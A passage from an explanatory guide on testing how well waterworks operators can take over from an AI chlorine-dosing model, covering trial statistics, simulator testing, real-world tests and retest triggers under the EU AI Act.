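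Statisticians use a rough correction for this:

effective trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* is how similar one person's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With eight operators, *m* is 7.5. If *r* is 0.3, the 60 trials are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 15%. If one operator does all 60, they are equivalent to about three, which is almost no evidence.

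The waterworks has only eight operators, so it can't do much about this alone. A provider that tests 60 operators from different customers once each would learn far more from the same number of trials. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of error the testers thought of.

### When a live test is too dangerous

A provider should not under-dose a town's water to test whether the night operator notices. For such faults, it can connect a real PLC and a real operator screen to a computer that simulates the river, tank and pumps, which engineers call hardware-in-the-loop testing. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that virtual controllers can speed up testing that doesn't need to model physical effects.

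The NRC would run the control room's part of a demonstration in the plant's training simulator while other staff carry out the work in the plant as far as safety allows. If they can't turn a valve while the reactor is running, the plant can time that step during a shutdown. If that isn't possible either, the plant should collect several independent estimates and treat them with caution, because operators can be optimistic about their speed.

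The waterworks could split its time budget in the same way. It could use the simulator to measure how long operators take to notice and diagnose an under-dose, and time the remaining steps on site, since those are safe to time there.

A simulator can give misleading results. If the provider builds it from the same river data that trained the dosing model, it will also lack the kind of flood that makes the model fail. The engineers should first feed in records of a real muddy-water event and check that the simulated chlorine follows the measured chlorine. People may also be calmer in a simulation because they know no one can get ill.

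The provider eventually needs to test takeover in a real plant. Under the amended Act, the provider of an infrastructure system may test it in real conditions before it goes on sale, alone or with a future customer, if the provider follows the Act's rules and a testing plan. The warehouse robot's maker may do so only in countries that choose to allow such tests and adopt a framework for them.

### When to test again

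An override that passes a test may fail six months later. Langer, Lazar and Baum do not specify how often the tests should be repeated, but mention AI updates and changes of personnel as possible occasions.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same utility keeps using the system. Broadly, this is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines which changes qualify. If a model continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

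That trigger is too narrow for safety. Suppose the utility replaces its outlet valve with one that takes eight minutes to close instead of three. The AI hasn't changed, but the operator's response now takes 40 minutes, which exceeds the 36-minute limit. The utility should therefore keep its own list of triggers.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the model | Factory tests, wrong outputs, stop mid-action, handing back |
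| New operator | Switch to manual, local panel, hand dosing, wrong outputs |
| New pump, valve, analyser or PLC program | Every test that uses it |
| New river source or treatment method | Wrong outputs |
| Failed takeover, in a drill or in service | The test that should have revealed the fault |

The list includes a change in the process because, as CISA and ASD's ACSC note, it can make a model less accurate even if the software stays the same. Operators may then face kinds of error they have never seen in a test.

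Repeating every test after each update would be impractical if the provider retrains the model weekly. The provider can run the factory tests automatically on each version and save the trials with operators for larger changes. Small updates add up, so the utility also needs to repeat the operator trials on a fixed schedule. The NRC ties repeat demonstrations of complex actions to the plant's existing training cycle. That would suit a waterworks too, and an annual test is a sensible minimum.

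A utility that becomes the provider by modifying the system must arrange the new assessment itself. Since the July amendments, the original provider's duty to help has expressly included disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may make its system high-risk, but a company that already sells its chlorine model as high-risk can hardly do that.

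If a retest fails, the waterworks should immediately use the PLC's own rule for dosing and keep the model switched off until the companies have fixed the fault and repeated the test.
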